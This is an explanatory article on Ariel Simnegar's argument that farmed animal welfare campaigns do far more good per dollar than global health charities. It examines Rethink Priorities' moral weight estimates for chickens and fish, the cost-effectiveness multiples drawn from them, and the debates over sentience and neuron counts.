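# Ariel Simnegar on the moral weight of chickens, fish and humans

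## Simnegar's argument and the estimates behind it

Effective altruism is a movement of donors and researchers who try to work out where a given sum of money does the most good, largely by comparing causes. Among its "neartermists", who focus on beings alive today rather than on the distant future, global health and farmed animal welfare compete for the same money. Global health work mostly prevents death and disease among the world's poorest people, while farmed animal welfare work mostly improves the conditions of chickens, pigs and fish. To choose between them, a donor needs some view of how much an improvement in a hen's life counts compared with a year of healthy human life, and ethics has no settled method for deciding this.

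Ariel Simnegar, a donor and quantitative trader, took up the question in a November 2023 post on the Effective Altruism Forum. The post was addressed to Open Philanthropy, a large grantmaker that renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By Simnegar's count, animals had received an average of 17 per cent of its neartermist funding each year. Simnegar asked it to raise that share over several years until it approached a majority. If Open Philanthropy disagreed, Simnegar wanted public answers to three questions: how much weight it gave pleasure and pain relative to other goods, how much more it valued a unit of welfare in a human simply for being human, and what would have to change in its views for it to put animals first. Open Philanthropy replied but did not answer those questions directly. Simnegar repeated them in October 2024 in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* (AW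 is animal welfare and GH is global health), written during a week of Forum debate about where an extra $100 million should go. Simnegar added that most critics of the first post still agreed that the next dollar does more good if spent on animals.

Simnegar's case can be set out as four premises and a conclusion:

1. Farmed animals feel pain at a sizeable fraction of the intensity at which humans feel it. For a chicken, Simnegar puts the fraction at about one third.
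2. Campaigns for farmed animals reach very many animals for each dollar spent.
3. Pain matters a good deal to how well a life goes, even if love, knowledge and friendship matter too.
4. Belonging to another species does not by itself justify a huge discount on an animal's welfare.
5. Therefore the best animal campaigns do far more good per dollar than the best global health charities, and animal welfare should get most of the funder's money for present-day causes.

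Simnegar illustrates this with a choice between using $5,000 to spare 50,000 hens a year of serious suffering and using it to let one person have a lifetime of love and friendship. Multiplying the intensity of a hen's pain by the number of hens produces a gap that Simnegar puts at about a thousandfold. The premises about pain and species are meant to rule out two ways of cancelling that gap. The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise that a funder should move money towards whichever cause does more good with the next dollar. Open Philanthropy told Simnegar that it was unsure whether to do this across humans and animals.

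Counting the hens a campaign reaches is ordinary empirical work. The claim about intensity is harder to support, because nobody can directly compare a hen's pain with a person's. Simnegar relies on the Moral Weight Project for that claim.

### The Moral Weight Project and its assumptions

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that advises charities and funders, began the project in May 2021 with a team of philosophers, comparative psychologists, entomologists and animal welfare scientists. Open Philanthropy paid for roughly a third of the public work. The philosopher Bob Fischer wrote up the main estimates in January 2023.

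The team wanted to express changes in animals' lives in DALYs. A DALY, or disability-adjusted life year, is a year of healthy human life lost, and averting one is a standard unit of benefit in global health. The question is therefore at what point an improvement in chickens' welfare is worth as much as averting one DALY. In Rethink Priorities' *An Introduction to the Moral Weight Project*, Fischer separates two readings of this. A survey could establish where people are in fact indifferent between the two benefits. The project asks where they ought to be indifferent, and no one can answer that without taking a position in ethics. The team took four:

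- Utilitarianism: one ought to maximise expected utility.
- Hedonism: welfare consists only of experiences that feel good or bad.
- Valence symmetry: a pleasure and a pain of equal intensity change welfare by equal amounts in opposite directions.
- Unitarianism: equal amounts of welfare count equally, whoever has them.

Given these assumptions, an animal's moral weight, the factor that converts its welfare into equivalent human welfare, depends only on how much welfare it can have. Rethink Priorities compares welfare to water and individuals to buckets of different sizes. Filling or emptying a larger bucket matters more only because more water is at stake. An animal's welfare range is the difference between the best and worst welfare it can have at a given time, which the project states as a fraction of the human range. Over a whole life, the size of the bucket is the welfare range multiplied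 by lifespan. Over a fixed period, such as a year in a cage, it depends only on the welfare range.

Much of the narrowing of the gap between human and animal welfare ranges comes from assuming hedonism. Humans have language, long-term plans and abstract thought, but under hedonism these widen the human range only if they make feelings more intense. The team also defined "best" for a human as the average welfare of the average person in full health, because a DALY refers to a year lived in full health. This is well short of the greatest pleasure a person could feel.

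### How the team estimated a welfare range

No instrument measures the intensity of a feeling, so the team worked from theories about what feelings are for. On some theories, pleasure and pain represent what is good or bad for the animal. On others, they let it compare options on a common scale, or help it learn. Each theory suggests abilities that might accompany a wider range of feeling, and the team used these as indirect evidence, or proxies. It searched the scientific literature for more than 90 proxies in 11 farmed species. The unsigned *Moral Weight Explainer* sorts them into seven groups, including learning (for example, dropping a habit once it is no longer rewarded), responses to pain and painkillers, social behaviour such as mourning, and features of the brain.

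Reviewers graded each trait in each species from "likely no" to "likely yes". They recorded "unknown" where they found no relevant research, and the team then scored the trait as absent. As a result, a little-studied fish scores lower than a chicken with the same abilities that has been studied more. The team treated humans as certain to have every trait.

Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities turned these grades into numbers by simulation. In *Welfare Range and Probability of Sentience Distributions*, she explains that each grade corresponds to an interval of probabilities; "likely yes", for instance, covers 0.75 to 1. In each run, the program draws a probability from the interval, say 0.8, and assigns the animal the trait with that probability. It then adds up the traits, weighting those in which the team had high confidence five times as heavily as the rest, and compares the total with the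 human total. It repeats this 10,000 times for each species.

There are several ways to compare the totals. One model divides the animal's total by the human total. Another cubes both totals before dividing, on the idea that abilities compound. An animal with half the human total gets a welfare range of 0.5 on the first model and 0.125 on the second. Other models leave out social traits, use only the high-confidence traits, or concentrate on pleasure and pain. The team kept eight models of this kind and added a ninth that sets the welfare range equal to the animal's share of the human neuron count. It left out several others, including an "equality model" that the team excluded because critics could accuse it of unfairly favouring animals.

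The team made two adjustments before combining the models. The first concerns the rate of experience. Some animals can see a light flicker at speeds where humans see a steady glow, and they may fit more experience into each second. The team put the chance that this matters for welfare at 28 per cent. The adjustment helps explain how an animal's estimate can exceed 1, as it does at the top of the distribution for pigs.

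The second adjustment multiplies the welfare range by the probability that the animal is sentient, meaning that it has experiences that feel good or bad. Duffy began with probabilities that three Rethink Priorities researchers had published in 2019. She then raised or lowered them by comparing each animal's abilities with those that humans can exercise unconsciously, which are weak evidence of sentience. For chickens, the median rose from 0.82 to 0.90. The 2019 work did not cover carp or salmon, so the team gave them the starting distribution for crabs, with a median of about 0.31. The evidence barely changed it, and both fish ended near 0.33. Here too, the team counted unstudied abilities as absent. The low figure for fish therefore reflects the starting point taken from crabs and the shortage of studies at least as much as any finding about fish. Rethink Priorities sees no good argument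 for going below 0.3 for either species.

Finally, the team weighted the nine models equally and sampled from the mixture. The table shows Rethink Priorities' published welfare ranges, as fractions of the human range, beside the median probabilities of sentience from Duffy.

| Species | 5th percentile | 50th percentile (median) | 95th percentile | Median probability of sentience |
|---|---|---|---|---|
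| Chickens | 0.002 | 0.332 | 0.869 | 0.904 |
| Carp | 0 | 0.089 | 0.568 | 0.328 |
| Salmon | 0 | 0.056 | 0.513 | 0.327 |

Duffy's median welfare ranges differ slightly from the published ones (0.327 for chickens, for example), but not enough to affect any argument.

The low end of each distribution comes almost entirely from the neuron model. A chicken has about 0.24 per cent as many neurons as a human, which is why the 5th percentile for chickens is 0.002. The zeros for fish are rounded from 0.00016, the neuron share of both species, and don't imply that fish feel nothing. When Duffy leaves out the neuron model, the 5th percentile for chickens rises to 0.086, but the median only moves to 0.368.

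The welfare ranges in the table already include the chance that the animal is not sentient, so discounting them for it again would count it twice. Dividing by the probability of sentience gives the ranges these animals would have if sentient, which are 0.37 for chickens, 0.27 for carp and 0.17 for salmon. These figures are approximate because medians do not divide exactly. Most of the gap between chickens and carp therefore comes from doubt about whether carp are sentient. Rethink Priorities suspects that a lack of research explains much of the remaining difference. Assuming hedonism and sentience, it puts a credence of 0.7 on the claim that no vertebrate in the study has more than double the welfare range of any other, and 0.65 on the claim that all of them fall within a factor of ten of humans. Fischer treats these broad statements as the project's considered view and the figures in the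 table as placeholders.

### From a welfare range to DALYs

A welfare range measures how large an animal's welfare scale is. Valuing a reform also requires knowing how far it moves the animal along that scale. To illustrate the conversion with invented numbers, Rethink Priorities supposes that a hen's welfare range is 10 per cent of a human's, that a hen in a conventional cage is on average halfway between neutral and the worst state possible for her, and that a hen in a cage-free system is a quarter of the way down.

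Let the human range be 100 units, from −50 to +50. The hen's range is then 10 units, from −5 to +5. Leaving the cage moves her from −2.5 to −1.25, a gain of 1.25 units, which is 25 per cent of the negative half of her range. Averting a DALY preserves a year in full health, worth 50 units on this scale. Since 1.25 divided by 50 is 0.025, the reform averts the equivalent of 0.025 DALYs per hen per year, and forty hens spared the cage for a year equal one year of healthy human life. The percentages give the same answer, because 10 per cent of 25 per cent is 2.5 per cent. (The published page has 2.25 per cent at this step, a slip that does not carry through to its result.)

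The position of the neutral point can change the answer. In Rethink Priorities' introduction to the project, the same hen gains only 0.0125 DALYs, apparently because the calculation treats the whole human range as positive and divides by 100 units instead of 50. The DALY framework lends itself to this because it does not include states worse than death. Rethink Priorities also considers a hen whose range runs from −9 to +1, beside a human whose range runs from 0 to 100. It gives her gain as 0.225 DALYs, but a quarter of 9 units is 2.25, and 2.25 divided by 100 is 0.0225. The corrected figure is close to the original 0.025 because the hen's deeper lows and the human's larger positive range nearly cancel. If the human range stays symmetrical, with 50 positive units, this second hen gains 0.045 DALYs.

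If the project's median of 0.332 replaces the invented 10 per cent, the reform would avert 0.083 DALYs per hen per year, or one DALY a year for about twelve hens. That figure still depends on made-up positions for caged and cage-free hens. The Moral Weight Project did not assess how hens fare in either system, so anyone who uses its ranges needs another source for that estimate.

The figure of 0.332 measures how good and how bad things can get for a chicken at a given moment, relative to a human, discounted for the chance that chickens feel nothing. It leaves out lifespan, so it doesn't mean that three chickens equal one person. In an example from Rethink Priorities, a human who lives 80 years has sixteen times the total capacity for welfare of an animal with a welfare range of 0.5 and a lifespan of 10 years. By the same arithmetic, it would take about 160 laying hens, which live for perhaps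 a year and a half, to match one human. That ratio would matter for a choice between creating hens and creating people, but donors seldom face that choice. They usually choose between making hens' lives less bad and making human lives longer or healthier, and for that they need to know the size of each change.

### The 2024 book

In 2024 Oxford University Press published *Weighing Animal Welfare*, a free book edited by Fischer that develops the project's work and calls its results "tentative, proof-of-concept". In *New Open Access Book*, Fischer says the basic methodology is unchanged and stands by the main result, that many farmed animals can probably feel pain not much less intense than human pain.

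The book does combine the models differently, replacing nine equally weighted models with three: a simple additive model with 60 per cent of the weight, a neurophysiological model with 30 per cent, and an equality model with 10 per cent. The team had left out this last kind of model in 2023 as too favourable to animals. A comment on the forum post *might intense agony be widespread* gives the book's figures for shrimp as 40 per cent of the human range on the equality model, 6.6 per cent on the additive model and 0.035 per cent on the neurophysiological model. The weighted average is 8 per cent, and half of that comes from the equality model.

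The book's mean estimates are 0.40 for chickens and 0.24 for carp. Compared with the 2023 means in Duffy, chickens rise from 0.33 to 0.40 and carp from 0.18 to 0.24, while pigs fall from 0.48 to 0.44. Forum users have compared the book's means with the 2023 medians instead, which makes the carp figure look almost three times as high as before because carp's distribution has a long upper tail that pulls its mean well above its median. Fischer has since told Forum readers that Rethink Priorities now endorses the book's figures rather than the earlier ones.

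Simnegar's 2023 post predates the book, and *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin* contains no welfare ranges, so the argument still relies on the 2023 estimate of about one third for chickens. Replacing that estimate with 0.40 would raise the value of a hen campaign by about a fifth, which is small compared with the claimed thousandfold gap.

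## From welfare ranges to a comparison of chickens, fish and humans

Simnegar's thousandfold gap is the good a dollar does in campaigns for chickens divided by the good it does at the top charities of GiveWell, an evaluator whose recommendations mostly prevent deaths from malaria and other diseases. Calculating it requires knowing how many chicken-years a campaign improves per dollar, how much better it makes each of those years, how much a chicken's welfare counts relative to a human's, and how much it costs to avert a DALY. The Moral Weight Project helps only with how much a chicken's welfare counts.

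### Where the figure of 1,000 comes from

Simnegar begins with figures from Holden Karnofsky's 2016 post *Worldview Diversification* on cage-free campaigns, which press companies to stop buying eggs from caged hens. Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, estimated that these campaigns spared over 200 hens from cages per dollar, and supposed that each hen's life was 25 per cent better for two years. Multiplying 200 by 2 by 0.25 gives 100 hen-life-years per dollar. The Against Malaria Foundation, then GiveWell's top charity, could save a year of human life for about $100. If a hen's year counts as much as a human's, the campaigns do 10,000 times as much good per dollar.

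At a moral weight of 0.332, the project's median for chickens, the multiple falls to about 3,300. Converting to DALYs gives the same result. At 0.083 DALYs averted per hen per year, 400 hen-years come to about 33 DALYs, compared with 0.01 for a dollar given to the malaria charity.

Karnofsky's inputs were rough. Emily Oehlsen, who led Open Philanthropy's grantmaking in global health and wellbeing, later explained that the 200 hens came from a quick calculation after several early successes in the United States. In a 2019 study of campaigns between 2005 and 2018, Saulius Šimčikas estimated only about 54 chicken-years per dollar for cage-free campaigns and 15 for campaigns on behalf of broilers, the chickens raised for meat. Replacing the 400 hen-years with 54 and keeping the guess of 25 per cent gives a multiple of about 450.

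For the figure of 1,000, Simnegar cites Vasco Grilo's *Prioritising animal welfare over global health and development?* (2023), which uses a different method. Grilo started from the Welfare Footprint Project's estimates of how long broilers spend in four grades of pain: annoying, hurtful, disabling and excruciating. He counted hurtful pain as 10 times as bad as annoying pain, disabling as 100 times as bad as hurtful, and excruciating as 1,000 times as bad as disabling. With these weights and a welfare range of 0.332, a year in better conditions is worth as much to a broiler as 2.1 years of average human life. At 15 chicken-years per dollar, the campaigns produce the equivalent of 31.5 human-years per dollar. GiveWell's cheapest option saved a life for $3,500, or 0.0176 human-years per dollar at an African life expectancy of 61.7 years. The figure for the campaigns is 1,790 times as high,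 although Simnegar quoted the ratio as 1,710.

This calculation is for broilers, but Simnegar uses it to support a claim about cage-free campaigns. A later estimate by Grilo of 1,510 combined a count of both hens and broilers with a welfare gain calculated only for broilers.

### McDoodles's complaint

Hamish McDoodles, a commenter on the 2023 post, called the multiple the post's key claim and asked why Simnegar had not spelled out the calculation. McDoodles then tried to calculate it, using Šimčikas's median of 41 chicken-years per dollar for both kinds of campaign, a welfare range of 0.332 and $100 per DALY. He got about 700, which implies roughly 0.17 DALYs per improved chicken-year. McDoodles still thought the underlying research was too inconclusive to be the sole basis for large funding decisions.

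Simnegar gave two reasons for not committing to one analysis: a precise multiple might understate the uncertainty, and critics could reasonably attack any set of assumptions behind it, whereas the post was meant to show that the conclusion is hard to avoid. Simnegar believed that most plausible assumptions would give a multiple of around 1,000 once a reader accepted Rethink Priorities' weights. But without a specific analysis, readers could not see that the cited figure was for broilers, or how much it depended on Grilo's weights for severe pain.

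The two also disagreed about the pessimistic case. McDoodles had multiplied the 5th percentiles of the inputs, while acknowledging that this was not strictly correct. Simnegar illustrated the error with the example of a bridge that falls only if three independent supports all break. If each support has a 5 per cent chance of breaking in a year, the bridge has about a 0.01 per cent chance of falling. For the bridge to have a 5 per cent chance of falling, each support would need a 37 per cent chance of breaking. Similarly, several inputs are seldom all very low at once, so multiplying their 5th percentiles gives a result far below the 5th percentile of the product. Simnegar first said that the right inputs would be at the 20th percentile or higher, but a simulation with three equally uncertain inputs gave the 16th percentile, and Simnegar apologised for the overstatement.

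The correction is sound but makes less difference here than in the example, because one input is much more uncertain than the others. The 95th percentile of the chicken's welfare range is more than 400 times the 5th, while Šimčikas's interval for chicken-years per dollar runs only from 9.6 to 120. Setting the welfare range to its 5th percentile of 0.002 and keeping the other inputs at their central values reduces a multiple of 1,000 to 6, and a multiple of 100 to 0.6. Simnegar thought that the campaigns would probably still be several times as cost-effective as GiveWell's charities at that welfare range, which is true if the original multiple is 1,000 but not if it is 100. In a later comment, Simnegar accepted that cage-free campaigns would probably be less cost-effective than the best global health work at the 5th-percentile weights.

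### How much a reform is worth to a chicken

Simnegar's premise is that hurting a chicken probably hurts it about a third as much as hurting a human in a similar way. A welfare range compares only the extremes of what each can feel, so it does not establish this. Applying it to a particular injury requires assuming that the injury moves the chicken and the human equally far down their own scales, and that the same share of each scale lies below neutral. Suppose a broken leg takes a person 30 per cent of the way to the worst possible state. If it also takes a chicken 30 per cent of the way to its own worst state, the chicken suffers a third as much. At 60 per cent it suffers two thirds as much, and at 10 per cent about a ninth. One third is a reasonable default when the proportions are unknown, but the Moral Weight Project did not measure them.

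The same difficulty arises with cages. Emre Kaplan, commenting in the Forum's *Discussion thread* (2024) for its debate week on animal welfare and global health, saw little progress on estimating how much leaving a cage is worth to a hen in human terms, and did not think that welfare ranges answered the question. Kaplan had even greater misgivings about measuring the effects of advocacy, and was more comfortable defending GiveWell's estimates, which do not cover advocacy. But Kaplan also thought that uncertainty about animals' moral worth was a reason not to dismiss them confidently.

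The answer depends heavily on how bad the worst pain is compared with how good an ordinary day is. Under the DALY conversion that Rethink Priorities used to illustrate its ranges, a year in full health is worth half the human range. Lifting a chicken from the worst possible state to neutral for a year is then worth 0.332 DALYs, and no reform that only removes suffering can be worth more per chicken-year. Grilo's estimate of 2.1 human-years per chicken-year is about six times that ceiling. Grilo treats excruciating pain as the bottom of the scale, makes it 100,000 times as bad as hurtful pain, and assumes that an hour awake is as good for a person as an hour of hurtful pain is bad. Both calculations use a welfare range of 0.332 for chickens, but Grilo's assumptions make a human year a far smaller unit, with an average year of life taking up about one 300,000th of the human range.

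There is a case for moving away from the simpler scale. One commenter objected that McDoodles had equated extending a life with moving someone from the bottom of their welfare range to the top, when an hour's change from the worst torture to the greatest happiness is surely worth more than an extra hour of ordinary life. It is hard to say how much more. On Grilo's weights, less than a second of excruciating pain cancels out a day of very happy life. In a November 2023 report, Rethink Priorities valued a year of excruciating pain at 60 to 150 DALYs, so about a quarter of an hour of it cancels out a healthy day.

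These choices change the multiple considerably. In the comments on *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, the user titotal pointed out that Rethink Priorities' later analyses gave much lower figures than 1,000, even though they used the same welfare ranges and Šimčikas's work. Its November 2023 report implied a multiple of about 60, and its online calculator about 35. Titotal's attempt to reproduce the results gave about 100. Simnegar tentatively suggested that the figures differed because Grilo had weighted severe pain very heavily, and Grilo agreed that this accounted for much of the difference. Simnegar was "very open to updating", but added that every comparison still put animal welfare orders of magnitude ahead. A multiple of 35 clearly favours animals, though it is closer to one order of magnitude than to three.

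### Average and marginal returns

Most of these figures are averages over money campaigners have already spent, including on the easiest victories. A funder deciding where to send more money needs the marginal multiple, which compares what the next dollar would achieve in each cause. A commenter from Charity Entrepreneurship, which helps start new charities, noted that GiveWell already estimates the effect of future donations to its charities, whereas the estimates for chickens are based on past campaigns that succeeded. Comparing the two directly therefore favours chickens.

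Simnegar anticipated this by allowing that the next dollar might do a tenth as much good as the average one, which would reduce the multiple from 1,000 to 100. Simnegar was more cautious here than Oehlsen, who put the marginal opportunity at about a fifth of Šimčikas's average because funders had already taken many of the strongest opportunities.

Grilo (2024), in *Cost-effectiveness of corporate campaigns for chicken welfare*, applied Oehlsen's factor of one-fifth, cut the weight of disabling pain to a tenth of its earlier value, and estimated hens and broilers separately. For cage-free campaigns, this gives 10.8 hen-years per dollar, each worth about 0.45 DALYs. The resulting multiple is 462, after a small adjustment for the extra hens needed to lay the same number of eggs. Without Oehlsen's factor, the multiple would be about 2,300. The table compares the main estimates.

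| Estimate | Campaigns | Average or marginal | Multiple |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky's 2016 inputs, with a weight of 0.332 | Cage-free | Average of early campaigns | about 3,300 |
| Grilo (2023) | Broiler | Average | 1,790 |
| McDoodles | Both | Average | about 700 |
| Grilo (2024) | Cage-free | Marginal | 462 |
| Grilo (2024) | Broiler | Marginal | 168 |
| Simnegar's allowance | Cage-free | Marginal | about 100 |

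Aaron Bergman, in the *Discussion thread*, thought the true marginal figure might be anywhere from 5 to 1,000 but found it very hard to get below 1. That would be enough to favour animals for the next dollar, but Simnegar asked for much more than that. Raising animal welfare from 17 per cent of a large budget to a majority would take the funder well past today's margin, and returns might fall along the way. Fischer agreed that Open Philanthropy should probably spend more on animals, but did not know whether good uses existed for another $100 million. Some human causes, such as giving cash to poor people, can absorb large sums with little loss of effectiveness, while returns to animal work might drop steeply. Simnegar proposed to scale up over several years, and argued that large new animal projects would probably still beat spending on humans even if they were ten times less cost-effective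 than chicken campaigns. A tenfold drop from an average of 1,000 would leave a multiple of 100, but a tenfold drop from 35 would leave 3.5.

### Open Philanthropy's reply

Oehlsen wrote that Open Philanthropy estimated the gap between marginal opportunities to be "within one order of magnitude, not three", which it regarded as within the margin of error. Open Philanthropy had not focused on comparing the two causes directly, and each had its own standard for grants.

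Oehlsen named three quantities as the most important and hardest to estimate: moral weights, the numbers of humans and chickens that a marginal grant affects, and the "welfare range". Unlike Rethink Priorities, Oehlsen used "welfare range" to mean whether bad experiences are worse than good ones are good. Open Philanthropy used lower moral weights than Rethink Priorities, drawing partly on earlier work by Luke Muehlhauser, and a much narrower welfare range than the one it saw in Grilo's analysis. The remark about the range puzzled Grilo, who had used Rethink Priorities' 0.332. Oehlsen was probably referring to the enormous gap between ordinary life and the worst pain in Grilo's calculation.

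Oehlsen also restated the thousandfold claim as a trade, in which 0.85 chicken-years of better farming conditions are worth one year of human life. Grilo's inputs produce the same number. At 15 chicken-years or 0.0176 human-years per dollar, a multiple of 1,000 makes 15 chicken-years worth 17.6 human-years. On these inputs, a year of reform for one broiler counts for more than a year of human life, so Simnegar's multiple does not come only from the number of animals that a dollar reaches. The trade is less extreme for cage-free campaigns. At 54 hen-years per dollar, the same multiple makes about three hen-years out of the cage worth one year of human life.

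The factor of five for marginal returns reduces 1,000 to 200. To reach a gap of ten or less, Open Philanthropy's other assumptions must lower the multiple by a further factor of at least 20. Oehlsen did not say how much of that reduction came from moral weights, and declined to give precise numbers in case readers relied on them too heavily. Muehlhauser's published guesses are too wide to show it either, since the 2018 range put a year of chicken life at between 0.00005 and 10 years of human life, with 80 per cent confidence.

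Simnegar replied by quoting Karnofsky, who had thought it unlikely that the ratio would fall in the narrow range where the two causes are about equally cost-effective. Open Philanthropy now estimated that it was near that range. Simnegar asked whether Open Philanthropy would change its allocations if further research moved the ratio away from that range again, and whether it would publish its moral weights. Oehlsen expected Open Philanthropy to change its allocations if it became confident both that it should equalise returns across the two causes and that the differences were large, but only after giving its staff ample notice. Oehlsen could not promise when or whether it would publish more about its methods.

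A year later, in *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar suggested that even these estimates might favour animals, since Open Philanthropy could have said that global health looked better but didn't. Open Philanthropy's wording is consistent with that reading but doesn't confirm it. Simnegar also found it hard to see why a funder that considered the two causes roughly equal would give global health six times as much. Oehlsen's reply suggests that Open Philanthropy had never set the split by comparing the two. This explains how the funder arrived at its allocation but doesn't provide the justification Simnegar was asking for.

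### Fish

Simnegar's worked example is about hens, and they say little about fish. In *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, they cite the almost tenfold growth in the number of farmed fish since 1990 as an example of how economic growth can harm animals. They also favour humane slaughter, because it reduces animals' suffering without much affecting how many exist. Elsewhere, Simnegar compares how a post about fish farming was received on the Effective Altruism Forum and on LessWrong, a related site, and takes the difference as a sign that rationalists on LessWrong are quicker to dismiss animal welfare.

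By Rethink Priorities' median estimates, a chicken's welfare range is about 3.7 times a carp's. A factor of about 2.8 comes from the lower probability that carp are sentient, and a factor of about 1.35 comes from the difference in their welfare ranges if both are sentient. On a logarithmic scale, doubt about sentience accounts for roughly three quarters of the gap. For salmon, whose range is about a sixth of a chicken's, it accounts for a little over half.

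Part of the remaining difference may just reflect the lack of research on fish, which lowers their scores. Rethink Priorities told a reader that it would have preferred a lack of research to make an estimate less certain rather than lower, but it could not find a starting point it trusted. A campaign that did as much for each carp as a cage-free campaign does for each hen, at the same cost per animal, would have a multiple a little over a quarter as large. That would still be substantial if the multiple for hens is in the hundreds.

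Moving a hen out of a cage changes a year or more of her life, but fish campaigns often seek humane slaughter, which changes only a fish's last minutes. Farms kill most sea bream and sea bass by putting them in ice slurry. In the comments on *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Grilo argued for electrical stunning, which makes a fish unconscious in under a second. Another commenter replied that the shock might be excruciating and the cold numbing, and that nobody knew which was worse for a fish. A slow death in ice seems likelier to be the more painful, but the value of sparing a fish those minutes depends almost entirely on how heavily one weights brief, severe pain. Grilo estimated that a similar programme for shrimp was 43,500 times as cost-effective as GiveWell's top charities using Grilo's own pain weights, and about 49 times using Rethink Priorities'.

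## Uncertainty about sentience and intensity of feeling

Simnegar takes Rethink Priorities' welfare range of 0.332 for chickens as given in calculating the multiples. Critics often call this number too speculative to guide large grants, but for different reasons. Some doubt that chickens feel anything. Some accept that chickens feel pain but think it is much fainter than human pain. Others object to how Rethink Priorities averages over these possibilities.

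### Whether chickens are sentient

AGB, a Forum user, published *Multiplier arguments are often flawed* at the end of the 2024 debate week. In the comments, AGB said the argument for global health they heard most often from long-standing effective altruists was that animals don't count at all. Nobody had written a post defending this view during the week.

Simnegar answered that a sceptic would have to be nearly certain that chickens are not sentient. If they are sentient, the campaigns do so much good that even a 10 per cent chance of sentience would justify giving them a significant share of the movement's money, and probably more than they now get. The figure of 0.332 already includes a probability of sentience of about 0.9, so lowering that probability to 0.1 divides every multiple by nine. Simnegar's multiple of 1,000 falls to about 110, and the more cautious 100 falls to about 11. Starting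 from 100, global health is more cost-effective only if the probability of sentience is below about 0.9 per cent.

This calculation keeps the same estimate of how intensely a sentient chicken feels. Someone who doubts that chickens feel anything may also suspect that any feelings they have are dim, which would lower the multiple further. Helping more birds does not reduce the risk either, because if hens feel nothing, sparing 50,000 of them from cages does them no more good than sparing one. A donor who accepts Simnegar's 10 per cent therefore accepts a nine in ten chance of achieving nothing for hens. Expected-value reasoning permits that gamble, but a donor who wants to be fairly sure of doing some good could reasonably refuse it.

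Simnegar thought the true probability was much higher than 10 per cent. Pigs' brains have the same large-scale structures as human brains, painkillers affect pigs much as they affect people, and pigs in distress behave as terrified humans would. Simnegar also remembered feeling pain as a child, when they were probably less intelligent than an adult pig. Most of this is stronger evidence for sentience in pigs than in chickens, whose brains are less like ours. For birds, Simnegar cited the New York Declaration on Animal Consciousness, whose signatories see "strong scientific support" for conscious experience in mammals and birds. The signatories are more guarded about fish, according to the announcement on EA Forum Podcast (2024), holding that all vertebrates have a realistic chance of being conscious and that these animals' welfare merits consideration.

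Eliezer Yudkowsky, the founder of LessWrong, has denied that pigs are conscious. Simnegar took Yudkowsky to be relying on a higher-order theory, on which an experience is conscious only if the mind also represents itself as having it. Simnegar objected that Yudkowsky explained what the theory implies without defending it, and allowed no chance that it was wrong. The second objection is stronger, because someone who is 90 per cent sure of a theory that rules out consciousness in chickens may still give them close to a 10 per cent chance of being conscious. The philosopher David Pearce had also given Yudkowsky the counterexample of blind panic, in which people lose reflective self-awareness yet have one of the worst experiences they can have. A higher-order theorist might reply that panic leaves some simpler self-representation intact, but Yudkowsky did not respond.

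Jeff Kaufman, who takes a similar view, sketched his reasons in about ten minutes after another user complained that he had only asserted it. Kaufman asks whether there is anyone inside a system to experience anything. He accepts that even a nematode worm can have pain in the limited sense of adjusting its behaviour to avoid something, but he thinks suffering also requires experience. He is confident that adult humans have experiences because he has them himself and can talk to other people about theirs. He doubts that babies have experiences in their first few months. He is unconvinced by most of the behaviour that people cite as evidence of animal consciousness, because an engineer could often make a simple system do the same.

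Kaufman did not claim to have argued for this view, and estimated that defending it properly would take two months of full-time work. His point about simple systems still matters because the Moral Weight Project infers feelings largely from behaviour. One commenter replied that animals can learn to give something like a report. In a 1995 experiment, pigs learned to press one lever repeatedly when a drug had made them anxious, and to alternate between two levers otherwise. They then responded in the same way to anxiety from other causes. Rats have generalised in similar ways, for example from a drug to the presence of a predator. A sceptic can point out that people with blindsight, a condition caused by brain damage, respond correctly to objects they say they cannot see. The experiments weaken Kaufman's contrast between humans and animals but do not remove it, and they tested mammals rather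 than birds.

Kaufman gave no probability for chickens. He called experience in young babies "pretty unlikely", and a similar judgement about chickens would be compatible with a 10 per cent chance that they have experiences. To defeat Simnegar's argument on sentience alone, he would need to be far more confident that chickens lack experiences than his sketch suggests.

### Neuron counts and the intensity of pain

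A human has about 86 billion neurons, roughly 389 times as many as a chicken's 221 million. If intensity of feeling rises in proportion to neurons, a chicken's welfare range is about 0.0026, and every multiple based on a welfare range of 0.332 falls by a factor of about 129. Simnegar's multiple of 1,000 becomes about 8, and 100 becomes about 0.8. The multiple of 35 from Rethink Priorities' calculator becomes about 0.3, which would put GiveWell's charities well ahead.

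McDoodles preferred neuron counts because they are simple and fit the common-sense idea that a brain with more computing power has more consciousness. They also make about 300 years of chicken life worth one year of human life, which McDoodles found about right. A moral weight of 0.332 would make about three years of chicken life worth one year of human life, and McDoodles would not make that trade.

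McDoodles first calculated that, if animals are weighted by neuron count, animal charities do 0.7 times as much good per dollar as global health charities. After another user spotted an arithmetic error, McDoodles corrected the figure to 7 and conceded that animal charities still came out "an order of magnitude ahead". In *Why I Still Think AW >> GH At The Margin*, Simnegar lists this concession among the signs that critics agree about where the next dollar should go. But the calculation used the average results of past campaigns, and McDoodles had called it implausible that future ones would do as well. The figure falls to 1.4 if the next dollar does a fifth as much good as the past average, as Oehlsen estimated, and to 0.7 if it does a tenth as much, as Simnegar allowed.

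In a report for Rethink Priorities, the philosopher Adam Shriver argues against relying on neuron counts alone. The number of neurons is an imperfect guide even to how much information a brain can process, because that also depends on the connections between neurons, the distances between them and how fast they fire. Greater intelligence need not bring stronger feelings and may even soften them, since a person can take comfort in knowing that a pain will soon end. Some studies link greater sensitivity to pain with a thicker area of cortex, while others link more pain with less brain volume. Bees have very few neurons but can play and can use one sense to recognise an object they know through another, so it is better to test animals for such abilities directly than to infer them from brain size.

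These are good reasons to distrust the figure of one 389th, but they don't show that one third is correct. Differences in brain volume among humans are tiny compared with the difference between a human and a chicken, so we can learn little from studies of people about whether a 389-fold gap matters. Shriver concludes only that neuron counts "cannot be dismissed entirely" and that researchers should combine them with other evidence.

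Michael St. Jules, a former Rethink Priorities researcher who once defended neuron counts, puts the burden of proof on those who think humans feel pain far more intensely than chickens. If a chicken can feel excruciating pain, he asks, what would make the same kind of pain hundreds of times worse for a human? Self-awareness is one candidate, but intense pain takes over a person's attention and may leave little room for it. McDoodles found St. Jules's change of mind somewhat persuasive. The question has no agreed answer, which counts against confident claims that the gap in intensity is huge or that it is small.

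### The two envelopes problem

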